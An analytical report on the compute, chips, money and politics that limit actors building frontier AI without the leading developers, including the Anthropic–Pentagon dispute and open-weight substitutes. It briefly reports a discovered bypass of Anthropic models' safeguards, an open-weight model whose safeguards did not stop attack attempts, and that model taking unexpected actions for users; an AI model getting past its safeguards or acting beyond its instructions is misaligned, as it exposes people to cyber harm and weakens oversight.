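# What limits states and groups that try to build frontier AI without the leading developers

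## What an assessor has to establish

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, analyse documents, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job each. A few companies build nearly all frontier models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Anyone else who wants to use one normally pays for access or downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published.

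An assessor may have to judge whether a state or group that cannot count on buying AI from the leading developers could build a frontier system itself, how long that would take and what would slow it down. Announced plans are a poor guide. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 184 government-backed AI projects across 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. But CNAS's index of these projects, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, says only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital to develop a competitive frontier model.

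### How a frontier system is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Building one takes data, chips, electricity and people, and the steps follow a fairly fixed order.

Staff collect trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from web pages, books and code, then clean and filter them. They also need accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Thousands of these, or more than 100,000 in the largest installations, work as one machine inside a data centre with enough electricity to run them. Before using the whole machine, researchers experiment on smaller models to find out which mixture of data and which design will work at full scale.

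In the final training run, the chips pass text through the model, measure the error in its prediction of each next token, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error. This goes on for weeks or months. The training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP. The developer then trains the model further, first on worked examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a rule scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Without this further training, the model can continue text but is not very useful as an assistant.

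A South Korean project shows the sequence at a modest scale. According to CNAS, a consortium led by SK Telecom assembled about 10 trillion tokens for a model named A.X K1. The main training ran for about 73 days of a roughly four-month project, on a cluster that grew from 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 accelerators. The consortium also trained the model on supervised examples and with reinforcement learning. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If the consortium went through its data once, training therefore took 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

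That sum covers only the final training run. It leaves out the experiments needed to make the run work and the chips needed for inference (running the finished model for users). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, divides the leading developers' computing capacity among research, training and inference.

The inputs are also poor substitutes for one another. Extra engineers do not make up for missing chips, and chips sit unused without a grid connection. The scarcest input therefore limits progress, and a surplus of the others helps little. China and the United States have different shortages. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, says China's electricity reserve margin has never fallen below 80%, twice what the country needs, and describes the underfunded American grid as a potential bottleneck.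 China is short of chips instead. Even the leading companies now have to wait for chips, and CNAS calls chip production a binding constraint on the industry's expansion in 2026.

The same reasoning applies to the parts of a chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* separates the logic die that does the arithmetic, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it to supply data, and the advanced packaging that joins them, because a count of finished chips does not show which of these is limiting production. An assessor therefore needs to find the one input that this particular actor cannot get more of, since averaging scores across the inputs will give the wrong answer.

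### A moving target and three different goals

The leading developers' training compute keeps growing while the actor builds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. At that rate, a state that sets out to match today's frontier and takes two years to do so will have between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth of the training compute that the leaders are using by then.

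Hardware has grown more slowly than training compute, though still fast. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the same rate for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2024, while Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At the lowest of these rates, an actor that somehow acquired a machine equal to the world's best and added nothing to it would have about 1% of the leading machine's performance after five years.

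Laws need a fixed threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets one at 10^26 operations of training compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and places both France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below it, based on third-party estimates. By the rough calculation above, A.X K1 is at about a fiftieth of the threshold. The threshold is useful for classifying companies at a given date but is a poor target for a forecast, because a developer that crosses it several years late meets the legal definition but may still be far behind the best models.

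How much the movement matters depends on what the actor wants, and here people often run three goals together.

Matching the frontier means keeping a system as good as the best, which requires the growth rates above for as long as the actor wants to stay level. A fast follower spends less, accepting a lag of some months in exchange for learning from what the leaders have already shown to work. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model of July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, illustrates the gap. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) relays a joint British and American government assessment of its skill at cyber-attack. On 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, full control over what code runs, while the most capable closed models reached it on about twenty on average. On a simulated corporate network, it finished the whole 32-step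 intrusion once in ten attempts, against six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The assessors had switched off system-level safeguards on the closed models, so ordinary customers would not see those scores, and the first comparison rests on a single benchmark.

The remaining goal is a model good enough for one military or security task, which can be far below the frontier. Switzerland trained a model named Apertus from scratch, and the Canton of Ticino then adapted it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. About two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch for governments have fewer than 70 billion parameters, at most a fortieth of Kimi K3's count. All of them lag far behind the frontier, but some are adequate for the work their owners give them.

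An assessor has to establish the state's or group's goal before estimating anything else, because what counts as "good enough" depends heavily on the task, as the Kimi K3 results show. One success in ten is plenty for an attacker who can easily try again, but useless to a commander who gets one attempt. On the 41 software flaws, no number of repetitions in the test would have closed the gap. A country's inability to build a frontier system may give no reassurance if it needs only the translation model or the one success in ten.

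### How cooperation can be missing

Developer cooperation means a leading AI company's willingness and legal freedom to supply an actor with its models, weights, staff or know-how. It can fail in three ways, which differ in how much else the actor loses.

A developer may refuse a customer or a particular use, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of military use. But a refusal binds only that company, and its competitors may accept the contract.

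The developer's government may forbid it to supply the actor. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. A government can extend such an order to every developer in its territory, and the order can affect allies as well as adversaries. The government can also lift the order as quickly as it issued it, so the actor has to guess whether the loss of access will last longer than the years needed to build a substitute.

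The actor may instead be under sanctions, in which case it cannot lawfully be a customer at all. This restricts the actor most, because sanctions can also reach its banks, its chip suppliers and the foreign specialists it wants to hire. Export controls on chips are narrower than sanctions, and the two lists of targets only partly overlap. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast of January 2025, the researcher Lennart Heim names China, Russia, North Korea and countries under arms embargoes as the targets of American chip controls. Of these, China still trades with most of the world, while North Korea hardly does.

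### Five kinds of actor

China differs from the other cases because it has frontier or near-frontier developers of its own. It lacks the cooperation of American companies and free access to the chips they use. Its developers produced 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States, according to a Stanford count reported by The Next Web. For China, an assessor has to establish how far behind the leading developers it will stay, and for how long.

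A coalition of middle powers would pool the money, sites and researchers of several advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues define a middle power more broadly, as a country that has no frontier developer but has some influence over markets or rule-making, which includes Kenya and Nigeria. Limiting the term to advanced economies better suits the question of who could pay. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have limited time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Middle powers acting without American developers would start with unequal levels of investment. The United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed public investment in sovereign AI that CNAS found.

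A heavily sanctioned state such as Russia or North Korea has a government's powers and budget but can buy little openly from the main suppliers.

Without its companies, the US government would have few AI chips of its own, although most of the world's AI chips are on its territory. Companies' share of AI supercomputer performance worldwide rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, and the public sector's share fell below 20%. More generally, Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a firm's headquarters nor its production site is enough to establish government control.

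The last kind of actor is a group with no state behind it, such as a criminal organisation, an armed movement or a private network. It has no territory where it can build openly, no tax revenue and no friendly government to apply for an export licence on its behalf.

### Where the ninety per cent figure comes from

Others already own most of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all five actors face this problem. The usual figure is that the United States and China together have 90% of it. CNAS uses this figure, and Woodward and Rogoyski take it from CNAS. CNAS cites a June 2025 Epoch AI note, which presents data from Pilz and colleagues showing about 75% for the United States and 15% for China as of March 2025.

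Pilz and colleagues compiled about 500 AI supercomputers from public sources and added up their theoretical performance by location. They counted a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine when it started up. They estimate that the dataset covers 10–20% of world capacity, but think the split between countries is broadly representative. The data are weakest for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

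A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is lower. It uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or 82% together. Because the two estimates use different methods, the drop from 90% to 82% isn't evidence that computing power is becoming less concentrated. The public data can't narrow the two countries' combined share much further than between 80% and 90%.

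Both figures measure where chips are located, not who uses them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes that the United States "controls" 75% of AI compute, but the data do not show control. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries' data centres, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that this remote access supplied roughly a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Some of the compute attributed to the rest of the world is therefore used by Chinese companies.

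Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A middle power that hosts one of their data centres supplies the electricity but has no claim on the chips unless it seizes them.

### The questions in order

An assessor can save work by asking first the questions whose answers might end the inquiry.

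1. Does the actor need to build its own system, or would an existing model do the job?
2. If it must build, how much computing power, money and electricity will the target take by the time the actor could reach it?
3. Which chips may it lawfully buy, or rent over a network?
4. How many more will reach it in spite of the controls?
5. Could it make its own chips, and at what volume?
6. Does it have people who know how to run a project of this size, and can it keep them?
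7. How much cost and delay do sanctions and trade pressure add?
8. Would the prospect of retaliation, sabotage or a damaged reputation stop it from trying?
9. If it is a group without a state, how far could it get?
10. For each of the five actors, which constraint binds hardest, and how long will it hold?

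## Does the actor need to build its own system?

Training a frontier system is the most expensive response to being refused access to one. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that it would cost a coalition of middle powers roughly $500 billion over four years. An actor can first try to buy from a competitor, negotiate an agreement that guarantees future access, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware.

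If a company refuses to supply an actor, the actor can switch to another supplier, but if a government ordered the refusal, the actor has to bargain with that government. A heavily sanctioned state can do neither and can use only the models it can download. In 2026 the US military had to change supplier, and soon afterwards almost everyone outside the United States learned that a contract with an American developer did little to guarantee access.

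### When a company refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*. One reason was that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme.

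Anthropic's terms for the military had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire with no human involvement. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a portal through which military staff use commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

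Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the limit on autonomous warfare because he did not believe Claude was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He supported the limit on surveillance because, he argued, AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon said it wanted neither fully autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance, but objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, worried that Claude might stop working in the middle of a mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier of a critical tool creates operational uncertainty when it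 reserves control over lawful military uses.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a penalty that the US government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential, and he refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

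The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Anthropic had presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

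The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build unwanted restrictions into Claude, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, despite Lin's point about installed models, these judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind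 of risk that the statute covers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

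### What the Pentagon did instead

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Pentagon was working to "develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools. The official, chief digital and AI officer Cameron Stanley, spoke of "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models) and of work to install a different one, which suggests that the Pentagon was adopting other suppliers' models rather than training its own. Running a supplier's model on servers or a cloud that the government controls does not make the government its developer.

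The Pentagon's later purchases fit this reading. The department reached agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Government Executive's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* reports that Michael concluded the department should never again be "single-threaded with any one model". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal, GenAI.mil, on 31 August. All three are versions of commercial models.

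It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon has replaced Claude. The approval that Vincent describes covers sensitive but unclassified data, whereas Claude's special position was on the classified networks. Before the break, people familiar with the dispute estimated to Defense One that restoring an equally powerful tool there would take anywhere from three months to more than twelve. Staff would have to rebuild the data feeds, work out again how to share data with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely, and check that the new model behaved as expected. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael replied "Not for sort of war activities", which doesn't rule out other uses. The quote comes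 from the partisan site Freedom Bunker's account of a CNBC interview, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's best model even during the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A senior official had told Axios in February that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work. For a customer with several willing suppliers, a company's refusal therefore means some months of integration work and perhaps a small loss of quality. A refusal would be much more disruptive if every frontier developer insisted on the same two limits, but several of them accepted the Pentagon's terms. Even Toh and Mullins, who want the government to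 recover technical skills that it has handed to contractors, focus mainly on its data systems and do not propose a full break from commercial technology.

### When a government refuses: the Fable and Mythos directive

A customer abroad cannot count on finding another American supplier if the US government is the one refusing. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement on its two most advanced models, Mythos and the more widely used Fable. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals working legally in the United States, and it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from Americans as well as foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski relay reports that the trigger was the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them.

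The government relaxed the order in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, which otherwise went only to approved American institutions. Foreign customers regained Fable, with tighter safeguards, on 1 July, nineteen days after the first letter. Businesses that relied on the models for daily work had been forced to stop in the middle of tasks, and they usually had no remedy under their contracts because the supplier was obeying the law.

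The United States had published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president publicly objected that a model that could vanish overnight was no foundation for Europe's governments. Some allied governments tried to protest or negotiate. Leicht thinks they misread the episode by assuming that an order that hurt them so much must be about them. In his account, Washington was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, without seriously considering the allies. If he is right, being a close ally offers little protection, because an ally can try to avoid provoking Washington but can't influence a decision made without considering it.

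The episode also shows that a useful guarantee must bind the US government, because Anthropic could have promised uninterrupted service in good faith and still have had to break the promise. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate such guarantees, but they also describe a precedent that suggests allies would trust them only so far. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

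A guarantee would be stronger if it put a copy of the model on the customer's own servers. Customers could lose Mythos and Fable within days because they reached them over a network, whereas Anthropic has no technical way to switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon has installed. An ally with such a copy would keep that version through any later dispute, but it would need the developer's cooperation to get the next one. However, a government that worries about foreigners using a model over a network will worry more about giving them the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, but the legal authority behind it remains, and Commerce used the same authority for the June 2026 letter.

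### Open-weight models as a substitute

An actor can download an open-weight model without negotiating with anyone. Nobody can then withdraw the copy, and no supplier sees what the actor does with it. The actor needs only enough hardware to run the model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would occupy 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which is the combined memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Serving many users at once takes far more chips, but even a few hundred would be well short of the 1,536 on which SK Telecom's consortium trained a much smaller model.

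It is harder to say whether such a model is good enough. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly assessed Kimi K3's skill at cyber-attack, publishing their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model. The assessment used ExploitBench, a test based on 41 software flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model but still well below the leading closed models.

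The simulated corporate network intrusion has 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed 17 steps on average, about 60% of the 28.5 completed by the leading American models. But it finished the whole intrusion only about a sixth as often as the strongest closed models. This gap is wider because a long task succeeds only if every step does, so modest weaknesses at each step compound. An actor that wants help with single steps under human supervision therefore loses much less by using Kimi K3 than one that wants the model to do the whole job alone.

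These results give a rough estimate of the lag in time. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, up from almost nothing eighteen months earlier, though none had finished it. Kimi K3 also got through a little over half of its simulated network in July, and finished once. If the two simulations are similarly difficult, which is uncertain, the open-weight model was perhaps four to six months behind the best models anyone could buy, and further behind those that developers had not released. The lag may be longer or shorter in other skills.

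An actor that runs the model also has to do work that a developer would otherwise do. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. The assessors found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. A state that wants the model for offence will welcome this, but a ministry that wants to connect it to its own systems has to build the controls itself.

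Whether releases of this quality continue depends as much on politics as on technology. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead, so countries that want a fallback in case Washington cuts off access to American models depend mostly on Beijing allowing the releases. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think China might restrict its companies' future models if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Releases could also continue while the models fall further behind. Leicht points out that followers learn from the leading models by using them and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They could do neither with a model that only the US government and a few favoured buyers can use.

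If releases stopped, actors would keep the models they had already downloaded. How long those models stayed useful would depend on whether the task changed. The Canton of Ticino's translation model will translate as well in five years as it does now. A model for defending networks becomes less useful every time an attacker gets a better one, so a downloaded copy might be useful for only a year or two.

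### Would a fast follower be enough?

A state that distrusts both Washington and Beijing could pay for its own fast follower, a project that aims to stay close behind the leading developers. Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues against this. If the US government locks up the best models and they confer a decisive economic and military advantage, a follower would still leave the state at the mercy of whoever has them, and the frontier is too well hidden to follow closely anyway. If the models stay on sale, the state would do better to import them and spend its money on using them well. He adds that the leading companies use their own best models to speed up their research, so the gap may widen on its own.

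The argument is strong if access is either shut for good or reliably open, but weaker if access is interrupted temporarily, as in the Fable episode. Foreign customers needed a fallback for nineteen days, and a model some months old would have kept most of them working. Many government tasks also have a fixed standard, which a follower can meet however far the frontier advances. Leicht grants that followers weaken American leverage a little and let their owners train models on private data, and he favours encouraging them through ordinary economic policy. He objects to treating a follower as the answer to a national emergency.

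However, a state does not need to build its own fallback for short interruptions. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing models like Kimi K3, it can have one for the price of the hardware. A publicly funded follower is worth its much higher cost only if those releases stop or the state cannot trust them, closed models remain unreliable, and the work can still tolerate a lag of several months. Those conditions could all hold, but a government that pays for a follower should be able to explain why it expects them to.

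Most of the disagreement is about how decisive frontier AI will be. Leicht says the evidence increasingly favours the worst case, in which only an owner of a frontier system is safe. But he doubts that any coalition will find the money or the political will to build one, and for now he considers managed dependence more realistic. Governments would negotiate access, attract American investment and tie American developers to domestic industries, so that cutting off access would hurt both sides. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar position without relying on his worst case. They think very few states can train models at the leaders' pace, so they would combine access guarantees with open-weight models, domestic control of the hardware that runs them, and pooled regional projects.

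Managed dependence doesn't help an actor that the United States regards as an enemy, and it may not be enough for an ally that needs the best capability in a crisis. Building its own system makes sense for either one only if the refusal of access will last longer than the project takes. Leicht thinks a fully funded coalition might deploy a frontier model about two years after the project starts if things went well. An ally that started such a project on 12 June would have regained access to Fable before it had hired anyone, but it would still have had no assurance that another order wouldn't cut off access again.

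## How much computing power, money and electricity the target needs

A developer can estimate how many accelerators it needs by dividing the training compute by the work one chip can do in the time available:

chips needed = training compute / (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips often wait for data from memory or from one another.

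The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10^14. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of this size would therefore need about 160,000 H100s to finish in 90 days.

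That figure is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is only about 114,000 chips running for 90 days. Each chip would then have done about 5.6 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is high for 16-bit training. xAI's public statements are vague, and Epoch AI warns that both its operation count and its chip-hours are very uncertain.

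Another developer might also need more chips than xAI did. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for Chinese companies training on H800s. These match the H100's top speed but have poorer memory and slower links between chips. At 25% utilisation, the Grok 4 run would take about 260,000 chips.

A longer training run needs fewer chips. About 54,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do the same work in nine months. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and methods keep improving and a competitor that starts later can overtake a very long run.

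Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 training run cost $490 million, based on renting the chips at about $2 an hour each, and used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. An actor that nobody will rent chips to has to buy them. Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a cluster of 160,000 would cost several billion dollars, not including the building.

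### How large a current frontier run might be

Grok 4 is now an old target. Epoch AI's July 2026 summary still lists it as the largest known training run, but there appears to be no public estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Even the estimates for 2025 models are rough. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the number speculative and thinks the true value could be as low as a third of that.

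The alternative is to extend the trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Starting from Grok 4, that gives:

| Middle of | Final run at 5x a year (FLOP) | Range at 4x to 6x a year (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days, at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | | 160,000 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2–3 × 10^27 | 800,000 |
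| 2027 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.8–1.8 × 10^28 | 4 million |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 3–11 × 10^28 | 20 million |

Enough chips existed for at least the 2026 run in the table. Epoch AI estimates computing power in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would give the same computing power). At the end of 2025, it estimates, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) 0.6 million. Four of the five could have managed the run, but only by taking roughly half or more of their chips away from customers and other research.

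The later rows may be too high. Part of the past growth came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Developers also don't use more computing power for every new model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI was too rushed to scale up its newer training methods fully, though Epoch AI expects the next flagship model to return to larger runs. OpenAI's spending on research computing still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so an assessor who tracked only the size of the final run would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

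### What the final run leaves out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many commentators took that as the cost of building a nearly state-of-the-art model, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Those omissions probably account for most of the cost. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research and development (R&D) computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing that year, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve-month periods, so the pattern holds across very different budgets. If DeepSeek split its spending similarly, the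 R&D computing behind V3 cost roughly $25–58 million. The same shares would put Grok 4 at $2–5 billion. Neither DeepSeek nor xAI is in the sample, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The rest of the money goes on experiments at several scales, on generating synthetic training data and on models that are never released. Some is wasted when jobs fail and chips sit idle while engineers look for the fault. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient because the model has to generate long attempts at each task before it can learn from them, and generating text uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning. In the formula above, a drop in utilisation from 40% to 10% quadruples the number of chips needed.

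A follower should be able to skip some experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. For now, an assessor shouldn't assume that a newcomer can avoid most of the research costs.

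Developers also need chips to run their own models. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber human workers at a frontier developer in 2027, and agents already write and run much of the code. A newcomer has no good agents at first, so it must buy access to them from the companies it hopes to match. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for this purpose.

Developers that also serve customers spend far more on computing than any single training run costs. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its spending in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It puts the company's total costs for all of 2025 at about the same amount, $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion was for training.

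### Leicht's budget for a middle-power project

Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years, from June 2026, is for a coalition that starts with no frontier developer and few chips.

| Item | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the useful half of the coalition's existing AI companies | 25 | Guess from current valuations |
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres, 5–6 gigawatts (GW) | 275–300 | Guess from one American developer's scheduled expansion |
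| Electricity | 3 | Guess |
| Grid improvements and power generation | 10 | Guess |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers until the new sites open | 25 | Guess, with Anthropic's rent for xAI's chips as a guide |
| Staff | 65 | Guess, with Meta's reported pay offers as a guide |
| Access to foreign AI agents for 18 months | 3 | Guess |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 | Guess |
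| Total | 486–511 | |

The items add up to his round figure. He says he is no expert on semiconductors or data centres and that his numbers there might be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

Some of the smaller items don't follow from his own inputs. The staff budget includes $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost only $3–5 billion over four years. The $3 billion for electricity looks too low. Data centres of 5–6 GW, drawing three-quarters of their peak power on average, would use 33–39 terawatt-hours a year. At the $0.08–0.20 per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, this would cost $2.6–7.9 billion a year, so the budget might not cover even one year of full operation. Correcting both items would hardly change the total.

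The chips matter much more. Leicht reasons that the project would serve few customers but do more research than an American developer, so it would need about as many chips as one such developer currently has scheduled, or about three million Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H100, and each chip does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s. Three million of them equal about 7.5 million H100s, more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

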